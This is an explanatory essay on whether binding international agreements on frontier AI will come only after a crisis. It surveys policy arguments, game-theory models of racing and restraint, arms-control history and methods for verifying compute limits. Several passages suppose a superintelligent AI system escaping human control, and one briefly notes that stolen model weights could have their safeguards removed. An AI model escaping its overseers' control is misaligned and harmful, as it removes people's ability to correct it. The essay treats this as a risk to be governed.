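# Prospects for coordinated international AI governance: why durable agreements may arise only after a crisis

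## The claim that AI agreements need a crisis

International AI governance is the body of rules, institutions and agreements through which states try to manage artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. Much of it dates from the years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman calls the international response fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding. Several analysts attribute the lack of binding rules to the incentives of the governments and companies that would have to accept them. They expect such rules to come only after a serious crisis, once doing nothing is worse for governments than agreeing. If they are right, diplomats negotiating a comprehensive AI treaty in 2027 will mostly be preparing drafts for use after a crisis.

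### Why one country cannot regulate frontier AI alone

Few companies can build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic develop such systems in the United States, using chips designed by NVIDIA and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of the computing infrastructure. Most of the other leading developers are Chinese. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover most frontier development, but one that excluded either country would miss a large part of it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, says that outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most consequential decisions out of public view.

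A country that regulates its own AI developers is still exposed to risks from developers elsewhere. Wilkinson and colleagues give an example of each of the three kinds of risk in the 2025 International AI Safety Report. The first is malicious use, where a small group anywhere could use a model to help engineer a pathogen, which would then spread like any other. The second is malfunction, where an autonomous weapon could misidentify its target and start a conflict between states. The third is systemic risk, where banks, hospitals and food distributors in many countries could come to depend on the same few model providers and fail together when those providers fail.

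Chesterman notes that strict national rules can also push companies towards more permissive countries. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and sees little sign of an arms control agreement between the superpowers. A government that slows its own developers has to worry that others will overtake them.

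### What counts as an agreement

News reports use "agreement" for several instruments with very different legal force. A treaty is a written agreement between states that legally binds those that join it. One example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, concluded at Vilnius in September 2024. Treaties often leave technical detail to other documents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, contains many numerical thresholds, but the commentary describes them as guesses that might well be kept out of a final text. It cites as precedent the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country negotiates the details of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

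In a declaration, governments state shared principles or intentions without taking on any legal duty. They may still refuse to sign one, as China, Israel, Russia and the United States did in early 2026 with a joint declaration on military AI, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. A technical standard specifies how to build, test or measure something, and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A company commitment is a firm's promise about its own conduct. For example, most major AI companies have agreed to follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Wilkinson and colleagues describe as non-binding and vulnerable to political pressure.

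The split between states and companies matters more for AI than for most subjects of diplomacy. Chesterman points to the Global Digital Compact, which United Nations members adopted in 2024. States committed to digital legislation that complies with international law, but only asked technology companies to respect human rights. A treaty constrains a company only when a government turns it into national law and enforces it.

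### Coordination, compliance and durability

Coordination is broader than any of these instruments. Actors coordinate when each adjusts its behaviour to that of the others so that all of them get a result none could get alone, and this may not require a treaty. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for slower, or "paced", development at the frontier. According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), the companies would have to agree on what counts as pacing and how to check compliance, perhaps through independent evaluators with access to internal models and logs. Governments would then have to clear away legal barriers, turn the industry's consensus into law so that nobody defects, and eventually extend it abroad. Coordination becomes a binding agreement, one that creates legal obligations for its parties, only in that last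 stage.

Agreement is also different from compliance, which means that the parties do what they agreed to do. US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Until someone specifies which decisions count and what involvement means, an outsider cannot tell whether either army is complying. The methods one party uses to check that another is keeping an agreement are called verification.

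We also can't infer much about an agreement's durability from how quickly it was signed. A durable agreement stays in force, its parties obey it, and it still constrains them after the conditions that produced it have passed. Leaders can sign an agreement within days of a shock and abandon it within a few years, once the fear that led them to negotiate has faded.

### Crisis, near miss and warning shot

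A crisis here means an event that people see as a serious and urgent threat and that forces leaders to decide quickly. It can be a disaster or a near miss, in which the harm almost occurs. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was a near miss, and Washington and Moscow set up their emergency hotline afterward.

A warning shot is an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger believable to governments and the public. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a dangerous AI system causes a major problem, and the international community shuts it down and deletes every copy. Governments see this as an early sign of much worse to come and agree to restrict the size of new training runs, the computations that produce new models. They then need verification so that each side can be sure the other is keeping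 to the limit.

An event counts as a warning shot because of the lesson people draw from it, so something that harms nobody might qualify, while a lethal accident that everyone puts down to bad luck would not. Chesterman mentions a possible harmless case. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, worries about cybersecurity led the Trump administration to arrange government scrutiny of frontier models before release. This was a real but modest response, and a national rather than international one. The scheme was voluntary and its tests were classified.

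### Three statements of the claim

The fullest version of this claim comes from Chatham House, where Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that robust international AI governance "may only become politically feasible following a crisis". They describe a deadlock in which neither the United States nor China will accept enforceable limits, and they doubt that better summits or clearer principles can end it. They think a crisis could, even if no one became wiser, because leaders would have less time to decide, opponents would find it harder to block action, and coordination would start to look like a solution. Their evidence comes from interviews with crisis experts and three past cases: the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, and COVID-19, which they count as a failure of international governance. They accept that limited coordination in narrow fields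 is possible without a crisis, so their pessimism applies to more ambitious agreements.

Anton Leicht reached a related view a year earlier. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, a March 2025 essay on his blog *Threading the Needle*, he distinguishes "a priori" (preventive) governance, which governments set up before powerful AI systems arrive, from "a posteriori" (reactive) governance, which responds to events. Leicht considers meaningful preventive governance nearly impossible, partly because of governments' incentives, as Chatham House also argues, and partly because of timing. On this view, even a well-designed treaty that suited every government's present interests would fail, because governments would revise their opinion of AI several times before it was ready, and each revision would reopen the bargain.

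Leicht expects something smaller than the Chatham House scenario, with "many small" moments rather than one big one. In this forecast, governments will improvise narrow deals at late-night summits on whichever problem has just become urgent, and some problems will never get a deal. The triggers Leicht lists include attacks with AI-made pathogens, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors, economic disruption that sets off mass migration, and an arms race that has become too expensive for those leading it. The model for the last trigger is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which became possible when Britain could no longer afford the competition and the United States had little need of more ships. That was hardly a crisis in the ordinary sense, but Leicht's essential condition is a sudden alignment of political incentives, which can happen with or without a disaster.

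Chesterman makes the claim most bluntly and briefly. His October 2026 essay, a review of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, says that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". He notes that the League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations the Second, and the IAEA the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He gives these examples in a single paragraph and doesn't explain how crises produce change. He is also writing about something larger than a treaty on AI, since the League and the United Nations were attempts to rebuild the international order. A government could sign a useful agreement on, say, testing frontier models without change on that scale. His main criticism of Maas is that proposals about what "we" should do about AI overlook the handful of firms and states that hold the power and may not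 want to use it for a common end. A crisis would therefore have to change what those firms are willing to do, as well as what states are.

All three regret the prospect. Wilkinson and colleagues write that a crisis is neither inevitable nor desirable, and call their own approach "explicitly second-best" because the ideal is agreement in advance. Chesterman calls the need for a crisis a "harsh truth". Leicht calls the reactive path "dangerous ground" and compares it with the making of the Treaty of Versailles, where leaders sidelined their experts because the public wanted Germany punished.

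### The argument in four premises

Put together, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Present incentives block binding international rules on frontier AI.
2. A crisis can change those incentives.
3. Lasting regimes in other fields mostly followed crises.
4. AI resembles those fields closely enough for their history to be a guide.

Conclusion: durable agreements on AI will probably come only after a crisis.

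Each premise can fail separately. The first describes the present and could go out of date. China's foreign ministry dismissed the September 2026 calls for pacing as fearmongering, but Singer thinks that position may well change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The second is only that a crisis *can* shift incentives, which even a sceptic might grant. The third depends heavily on which regimes one counts and how long after a shock an agreement can still count as its result. The IAEA, for example, opened twelve years after Hiroshima. One objection to the fourth is that AI changes faster than nuclear power or banking did, and that private firms have an unusual share of the control over it.

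Even if present incentives block agreement and a crisis can change them, it does not follow that *only* a crisis can. That claim needs either historical evidence or an argument that the other routes are closed or too slow. Wilkinson and colleagues argue the latter, warning that if the world waits for voluntary restraint, governance will come too late or not at all.

Critics propose other routes to agreement. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require the two countries to trust each other. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) expresses the hope that beliefs about AI risk will gradually converge as the risks become more apparent, and that dialogue between experts would speed this up. If either route works, incentives could shift without any single dramatic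 event. Leicht's point about timing counts against the gradual route in particular, because the terms of the bargain would keep changing as beliefs converge, while negotiators are still working on it.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

People who say that AI agreements "need" a crisis may be making a stronger or weaker claim. If a crisis is *necessary*, no durable agreement will come without one. If it is *sufficient*, a crisis will produce an agreement by itself. If it is merely *helpful*, it raises the chance of an agreement, but governments might also reach one without it. A single durable agreement reached without a crisis would refute necessity, and a single grave crisis that produced no agreement would refute sufficiency.

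Chesterman offers possible counterexamples to both the claim that a crisis is necessary for international agreement and the claim that it is sufficient. Governments acted swiftly to protect the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol, which he calls arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. On climate change, action remains difficult despite a slow-moving crisis and a fairly clear scientific consensus. He still argues that a crisis is necessary, at least for major institutional change, but the climate example shows that he does not think it is sufficient.

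Wilkinson and colleagues argue that robust governance "may only" follow a crisis. They say that regimes have "rarely" come from foresight alone, which allows for exceptions. They are firm that a crisis is not enough, because it guarantees neither progress nor good practice, and much depends on the institutions and technical capacity that exist beforehand. Leicht also holds that something must happen first, but accepts a wider range of events, and thinks that governments will waste the opportunity unless somebody has workable proposals ready.

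The claim that a crisis would help produce AI agreements is the easiest version to believe, and it justifies some preparation but not waiting for a crisis. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from technology company leaders already demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Someone can agree with them and still expect a disaster to speed up that work. Only the claim that a crisis is necessary gives a government reason to think that an attempt at a binding treaty before one is bound to fail.

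## Why rival states find it hard to agree

A government may stay out of a binding agreement on frontier AI because it would rather race, or because it would hold back but does not trust its rival to do the same. Better verification can reassure a distrustful government, but it gives no reason to stop to one that wants to win. The United States and China show signs of both motives, so it is hard to tell how much of the present deadlock would remain if each could see exactly what the other was doing.

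### What governments want

The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so according to Chatham House it has no incentive to bind them by treaty. Leicht agrees for most AI issues, and adds that Washington mostly wants other things from other countries, such as manufacturing, intelligence, military bases and help with export controls. But American law can't slow down a Chinese laboratory, so a US government that feared Chinese AI would have something to gain from a treaty with China.

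So far the main American response to that fear has been to try to stay ahead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and describe a widespread American belief that a race is already under way. They also note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which is hard to reconcile with trying to win at any cost.

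According to Chatham House, China objects to verification and cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to its companies' training processes or model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Whether China is racing at all is disputed. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, nor do they see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a programme that a government would have reason to hide. But if they are right, American policy is partly a response to a race that only the United States is running, and they warn that China may feel compelled to join if the idea of a race takes hold.

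Other countries have less to bargain with. Many developing countries depend on the United States or China for AI technology, and Chatham House finds that they put access to chips, data and computing power ahead of strict rules. The European Union has shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness because of industry pressure and fear of an American backlash. The British government promised AI regulation and then concentrated on attracting US investment. Leicht adds that the two AI powers might see any proposal from a middle power as an attempt to catch up. Countries that joined a Chinese proposal without equal American support would risk losing access to American chips and models.

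Leicht also blames governments' ignorance of AI. The Biden administration's diffusion framework sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, with India in the second tier and the EU split between tiers. Writing in March 2025, Leicht saw little of the hard bargaining that governments would have attempted had they understood the stakes, and concluded that foreign ministries were barely aware of AI. By November 2026 Trump and Xi were discussing military AI in person, so ignorance now explains less of the superpowers' difficulty in agreeing, though it may still apply to many of the governments that would have to join them in an agreement.

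United Nations bodies can do little to resolve these disagreements. The UN has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but it cannot overrule member states on technology. Chatham House adds that the UN lacks the technical staff to keep pace, faces spending cuts, and negotiates by consensus, which tends to reduce a text to whatever the least willing member will accept. The United States has also withdrawn from the World Health Organization and from climate accords. The UN's weakness is probably more a result of the deadlock than a cause of it. Washington and Moscow negotiated their main nuclear treaties directly with each other, and Washington and Beijing could do the same on AI.

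Even a willing government would have trouble showing that its own industry was complying with an agreement. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on infrastructure in 2026, while the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Regulators mostly rely on what developers report about themselves, which is a poor basis for assuring a foreign rival.

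### Restrain or race: a two-state game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can distinguish a lack of trust from a lack of interest. Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their frontier AI or race, without knowing the other's choice. Illustrative scores show how much each government values each outcome. Each gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

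Racing also carries a danger to everyone, such as an AI system that escapes human control. Call the expected loss *c*, which is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the damage it would do, and subtract it from both states whenever at least one of them races. State A then faces these payoffs:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3 | 0 − *c* |
| **A races** | 4 − *c* | 1 − *c* |

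A does not know what B will do, but thinks there is a probability *q* that B will restrain. The average payoff from each choice is then:

Restrain: 3*q* + (1 − *q*)(0 − *c*) = 3*q* − *c* + *cq*

Race: *q*(4 − *c*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*) = 3*q* + 1 − *c*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *cq* − 1. Restraint therefore pays only when *cq* is greater than 1, or

***q* > 1/*c***.

Racing gains A one extra point whatever B does, since 4 is one more than 3 and 1 is one more than 0. If B races, the danger already exists and A adds nothing to it by racing too. If B restrains, A alone creates the danger by racing and loses *c*. A therefore weighs a certain gain of 1 against a probability *q* of causing itself a loss of *c*.

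When *c* is 0.5, a state would hold back only if *q* were greater than 2, which is impossible because *q* is a probability. Each state therefore races even if it is certain that the other will hold back, and each gets 0.5 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

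When *c* is 2, racing alone is worth 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. A now prefers restraint if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to choose it too. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in Rousseau where hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and any of them may leave to chase a rabbit. Nobody in a stag hunt wants to exploit the others, but each needs to be confident enough that the others will cooperate before taking part.

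A larger danger lowers the trust a state needs in its rival before holding back, to 25% when *c* is 4 and 10% when *c* is 10, but never to zero. However large *c* is, a state that is certain its rival will race does better by racing too, so two frightened governments can stay in a race that both think is terrible.

This bleak result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) tests that assumption in a similar game about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. When the two players' risks do not add up at all and are large enough, the game is a stag hunt. When they add up fully, the same level of risk makes racing a bad choice for each player whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other. In the game above, with *c* at 2, restraint is likewise at least as good as racing for any *q*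 once a second racer adds half as much danger as the first. Much therefore depends on the technical question of whether two competing projects are much more likely than one to lose control of an AI system.

The model leaves out that states meet repeatedly and can punish cheating later. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) discusses how reciprocity can then sustain cooperation, provided that each side can tell cooperation from defection. Governments can also restrain a little or a lot, start from unequal positions, have to control companies with their own interests, and may disagree about *c*. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (Wagner, 1983) argues that these two games seldom fit the international conflicts they are meant to explain, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements when no authority stands above them. The simple game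 shows what each side would have to believe before restraint made sense, but not how a state could come to believe it.

### The security dilemma

A government can see what a rival builds but not what the rival intends. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account of why this causes trouble even between states that want to be left alone. The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could threaten German trade and colonies. Germany's new fleet, in turn, looked to the British as if it could only be meant for use against them.

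Leaders who do not notice the security dilemma make it worse, because they assume other states know their arms are defensive and so take any objection as proof of hostility. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo on what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a railway towards Seistan, on the Persian-Afghan border. The memo recommends building and leaves out the possibility that neither country might build. An AI policy focused only on who will win also leaves out the possibility of mutual restraint.

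Jervis argues that fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state can wait and see if it could survive being cheated, but has to act on slight suspicion if it expects a single betrayal to be fatal. Suppose that, in the game, a state that holds back while its rival races suffers a further loss *L*, on top of *c*. The condition for restraint becomes *q* > (1 + *L*)/(*c* + *L*). With *c* at 2 and *L* at 4, a government needs to be 83% sure that its rival will hold back, up from 50% without the extra loss.

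Many people in Washington and in the AI industry talk as though *L* were enormous, because they expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate all others. Jervis records the same reasoning in the debate over the hydrogen bomb, when supporters of a crash programme warned that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Russians got it first. Their opponents thought the American margin of safety was large enough that the country could wait. With AI, the equivalent disagreement is over how much a lead of a few months matters. Rendall and colleagues report doubts that a lead would be decisive, partly because spies could soon erase it and partly because nuclear deterrents might survive even against superintelligence. If those doubts are justified, the superpowers could take more risks for an agreement than they seem to think.

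Jervis thought inspection could ease the dilemma in which each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. Inspectors would calm immediate worries and warn of later dangers, although they could never guarantee that the other state's intentions would stay the same. He also suggested splitting a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side would lose much if the other cheated on one.

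### The price of being inspected

Rival states have not often used inspection, despite its apparent benefits. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring creates what they call a transparency-security trade-off. It has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that the state is complying, but whatever else it reveals may help an enemy attack.

In their model, one state may secretly arm and another watches it. The states can make a deal without inspectors if

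δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, and success gives the cheat *G* more than it would get after the deal collapsed. The left side is what the cheat stands to lose. *S* is the value the deal saves by avoiding a conflict or an arms race, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt before it succeeds, and δ discounts the future. If spies and satellites make τ high enough, the states need no inspectors. Otherwise, inspections can raise τ, but they also weaken the inspected state's position in any later conflict. If the inspections needed to deter cheating would expose too much, the states can make no deal that both would keep.

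Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods of arms competition. Iraq ended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because Saddam Hussein believed the inspectors would help the United States overthrow him. The CIA had in fact penetrated earlier inspection teams. The United States interpreted the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

Their account of the Washington Naval Treaty emphasises that battleships were easy to monitor, whereas Leicht's emphasised that Britain could no longer afford the naval race. Battleships were huge, took years to build and stood in open dockyards, so states could count them through ordinary espionage. The same powers failed to limit aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes and only intrusive inspections could have detected the switch. Britain refused such inspections partly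 because they would have revealed how poorly prepared it was. Both accounts may be right, in that the powers wanted to save money and were able to limit ships because they could check each other's fleets.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles shows that negotiators can sometimes soften the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile facility at any time, but then realised it could not accept them on its own soil. The later proposal gave inspectors access to a single production site and used a sensor that revealed little more than whether a departing missile was of the banned type. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that the sensor measured neutron emissions, which differed between two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside.

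For AI, the severity of the trade-off depends on what an inspector needs to see. It is mildest when inspectors count chips, because a register of chips reveals little about the models running on them. But a hostile government could still use the register to locate targets, which matters because some strategists expect states to threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. Barnett and Scher (2025) discuss this scenario at length in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.

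A training run is harder to open to inspectors. To confirm that a run stays within agreed limits, an inspector may need to know its code, its data and how much computing it uses. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) class research ideas and model weights as the core secrets of AI, and Leicht notes that a state might have strategic reasons to hide even a model's size.

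Model weights are the riskiest thing to let inspectors see, because an inspector who copies them leaves with the working system, whereas a visit to a missile factory reveals only some information about missiles. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a rival that stole the weights could wipe out years of advantage, remove the model's safeguards and spread the unprotected version widely. It describes protecting weights against the most capable attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security. A government therefore has good reason to refuse an inspection scheme that creates another way to steal them.

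AI also resembles interwar aircraft because it has both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that states want to limit the military uses of such technology without losing the civilian ones. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian versions of a general-purpose system are almost impossible to tell apart. They are more hopeful about a narrow agreement on superintelligence, which they think could work even with an imperfect trade-off.

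### How states could check an AI agreement

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to verify limits on AI. Most focus on computing power, because frontier models need thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the options into six layers, each of which could in principle provide separate evidence of compliance. The table combines its assessments with those in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

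| Method | What it would show | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | How many AI chips a state has, and where | Smuggled chips, and older chips that nobody declared | Manual counts are possible now; chips that report their own location need better protection against tampering |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether declared chips are present, and whether they are switched off | Undeclared sites; what a running chip is computing | Available at once to states that grant access |
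| Workload checks | Whether chips are doing what their operator declared | Disguised code or data; a large run split across many sites | Mostly years of research away |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, suspicious purchases, secret plans | Small or well-concealed projects | In use already, without the other side's consent |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations of almost any rule | A small group of loyal participants | Needs little new technology; effectiveness unclear |

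Advanced chips are easier to account for because few companies are involved in making them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures nearly all of those chips, and three firms produce the memory they need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and governments could halt production if tracking failed.

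Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but could link only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency could surely do better. Satellites can reliably detect the cooling equipment of data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, but they may miss smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposed verification schemes and expect the search for hidden sites to be the first to fail as dangerous AI requires less computing power.

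Workload checks are meant to show what a known data centre is doing without revealing its secrets. In one version, the operator declares every job its chips perform, and a verifier reruns a sample of them on a small cluster that both countries have secured. If the results match and the declared jobs account for nearly all of the chips' working time, little capacity remains for a secret training run. Devices on the cables between chips could record the data passing through, and power meters could estimate total computing. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, including several ways of cheating, but they expect skilled states to get around chip-based and device-based verification until much more research is done.

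A cruder option is to limit how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example with 128 chips that communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. They could still run a model that answers users' questions, but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run spread over many sites. The limit, which may be AI's closest equivalent to the missile sensor of 1987, needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code, though inspectors would have to visit the chips.

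Governments could also rely on physical access instead of new verification technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would station inspectors permanently on site and require operators to switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify. Its commentary cites the IAEA, which increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance alongside its inspections. This would work with today's tools, because a chip without power can't train a model. But the transparency-security trade-off leads rivals to refuse this kind of intrusion, and switching off chips would also stop legitimate work. Methods that would protect secrets still need development, so most of those that states could use now are intrusive.

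Delay may make the problem harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing tools are good enough for domestic reporting and licensing, but that tools for treaties between rivals are still in early research. Meanwhile, developers are learning to split training across many sites and to do more with fewer chips, and chip manufacturing is starting to spread to more countries. Verification research also carries a small risk, since *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that it could guide evaders.

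Two governments could also agree on exactly how much computing a model used and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, and that AI has no comparable test for whether a system will be harmful.

### Whether cheating would come to light in time

Detecting cheating is useful only if the other side can still respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. The follower gets most of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it gains less from them as the gap closes. It would therefore need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. During that time, the leader could discover cheating and resume development before the follower caught up.

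The margin shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. A follower that broke the agreement after two years would reach the frozen frontier in under six months. Shorter warning requires more monitoring, and eventually monitoring costs more than one of the countries gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

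These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes several of the main inputs from a scenario and assumes others, including that computing power doubles every six months. The mechanism is still worth taking seriously because it suggests that two closely matched countries have the hardest time agreeing. Neither has a margin in which to react, since a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Gan also counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not the secrets it might expose. States that worry about exposing secrets might find even an inexpensive inspection unacceptable.

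### Conflicting interests or a shared danger?

All of this work on verification assumes that both governments would want an agreement if they could trust it, which Leicht doubts. Leicht thinks the real obstacle is that national interests conflict, and that many AI safety advocates mistake this for a coordination problem that a clever enough proposal could solve to everyone's satisfaction. Progress on verification has made it more technically feasible but has not made it acceptable to governments that closely guard their leading models.

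Game theorists call the most extreme version of this view a deadlock, in which each side would rather both race than both hold back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses such a game, where each player earns 2 points per round if both develop AI unsafely and only 1 if both develop it safely. Perfect inspections would not help these players, because neither wants the agreement that the inspections would protect.

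A big enough danger can change this. Over the whole race in that experiment, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety becomes the better outcome once the risk of disaster exceeds 9/68, or about 13%. Players are still tempted to be unsafe in any single round, so the deadlock turns into something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and verification becomes useful again.

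Those who see loss of control as a shared danger think the real risk is already high enough. A superintelligent AI that escaped its makers would threaten Americans and Chinese alike, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) rank the resulting preferences. Each country most prefers mutual restraint, then racing alone, then both racing, and finally restraining alone. This is the stag hunt from the game above, at *c* = 2. But they chose the values that produce this ranking, and they say only that cooperation is realistic *if* the leading nations come to understand the risks.

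Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider loss of control the default result of building superintelligence soon, and they regard every path except an internationally coordinated halt as unacceptably dangerous. But they want governments to start by building an "off switch", the ability to stop frontier development together once the political will exists. This would prepare for agreement between governments that do not yet share Barnett and Scher's view of the danger.

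Experts disagree about how large the danger is. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the survey, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. Each government acts on its own estimate of the danger, so one that doesn't believe in it won't see it as a reason to hold back, even if its rival does.

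Fear of AI can also push a government to race rather than cooperate. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should race *because* AI is dangerous, since a comfortable lead would give it time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would be intimidated and would not strike first, and that Washington would spend its lead on safety. In the game's condition for holding back, *q* > 1/*c*, *c* is the loss that a state causes by racing when its rival has held back. A government that trusts its own laboratories and fears only foreign ones will estimate *c* to be near zero, and will race however frightened it is. The shared-danger argument therefore works only on leaders who think their own country could lose control too.

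A state's willingness to agree with its rivals can change when its leaders change their minds or are replaced. A crisis can cause this, but perhaps other events can too. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can create opportunities for arms control between adversaries.

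## How a crisis could change what governments accept

Experts usually know about a danger long before governments act on it. To prompt action, a crisis has to change how much attention leaders give the danger, who can block a decision, or how leaders weigh an agreement against doing nothing. Political scientists have studied these effects for decades, mostly within single countries. Their work gives good reason to expect that governments would act on AI after a serious AI crisis, but less reason to expect that rivals would act together.

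### Problems, solutions and politics

In the 1980s the American political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three mostly independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem that needs action. In the solutions stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years before any politician wants one. The politics stream consists of changes in public mood, election results and pressure from interest groups. A large change becomes possible when the streams meet, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Because windows close quickly, change depends heavily on policy entrepreneurs, the people who have a proposal ready and push it through while the window is open.

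A crisis first affects the problem stream. Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, studied sudden, visible and harmful events, which he called focusing events. Officials and the public learn of such an event at almost the same time, so people who prefer the status quo have little chance to keep it off the agenda. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, and found that an event changed policy more where an organised group was ready to use it.

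Kingdon and Birkland were explaining decisions within a single country. An agreement between the United States and China needs a policy window to open in both countries at the same time, and a proposal that suits both governments. A shock that hit both countries could open both windows. Wilkinson and colleagues add that authority tends to concentrate during a crisis, so a few leaders or technical experts can bypass the people who would normally block them. This works only while others accept that authority as legitimate, and some obstacles would remain. For example, an American president would still need two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty.

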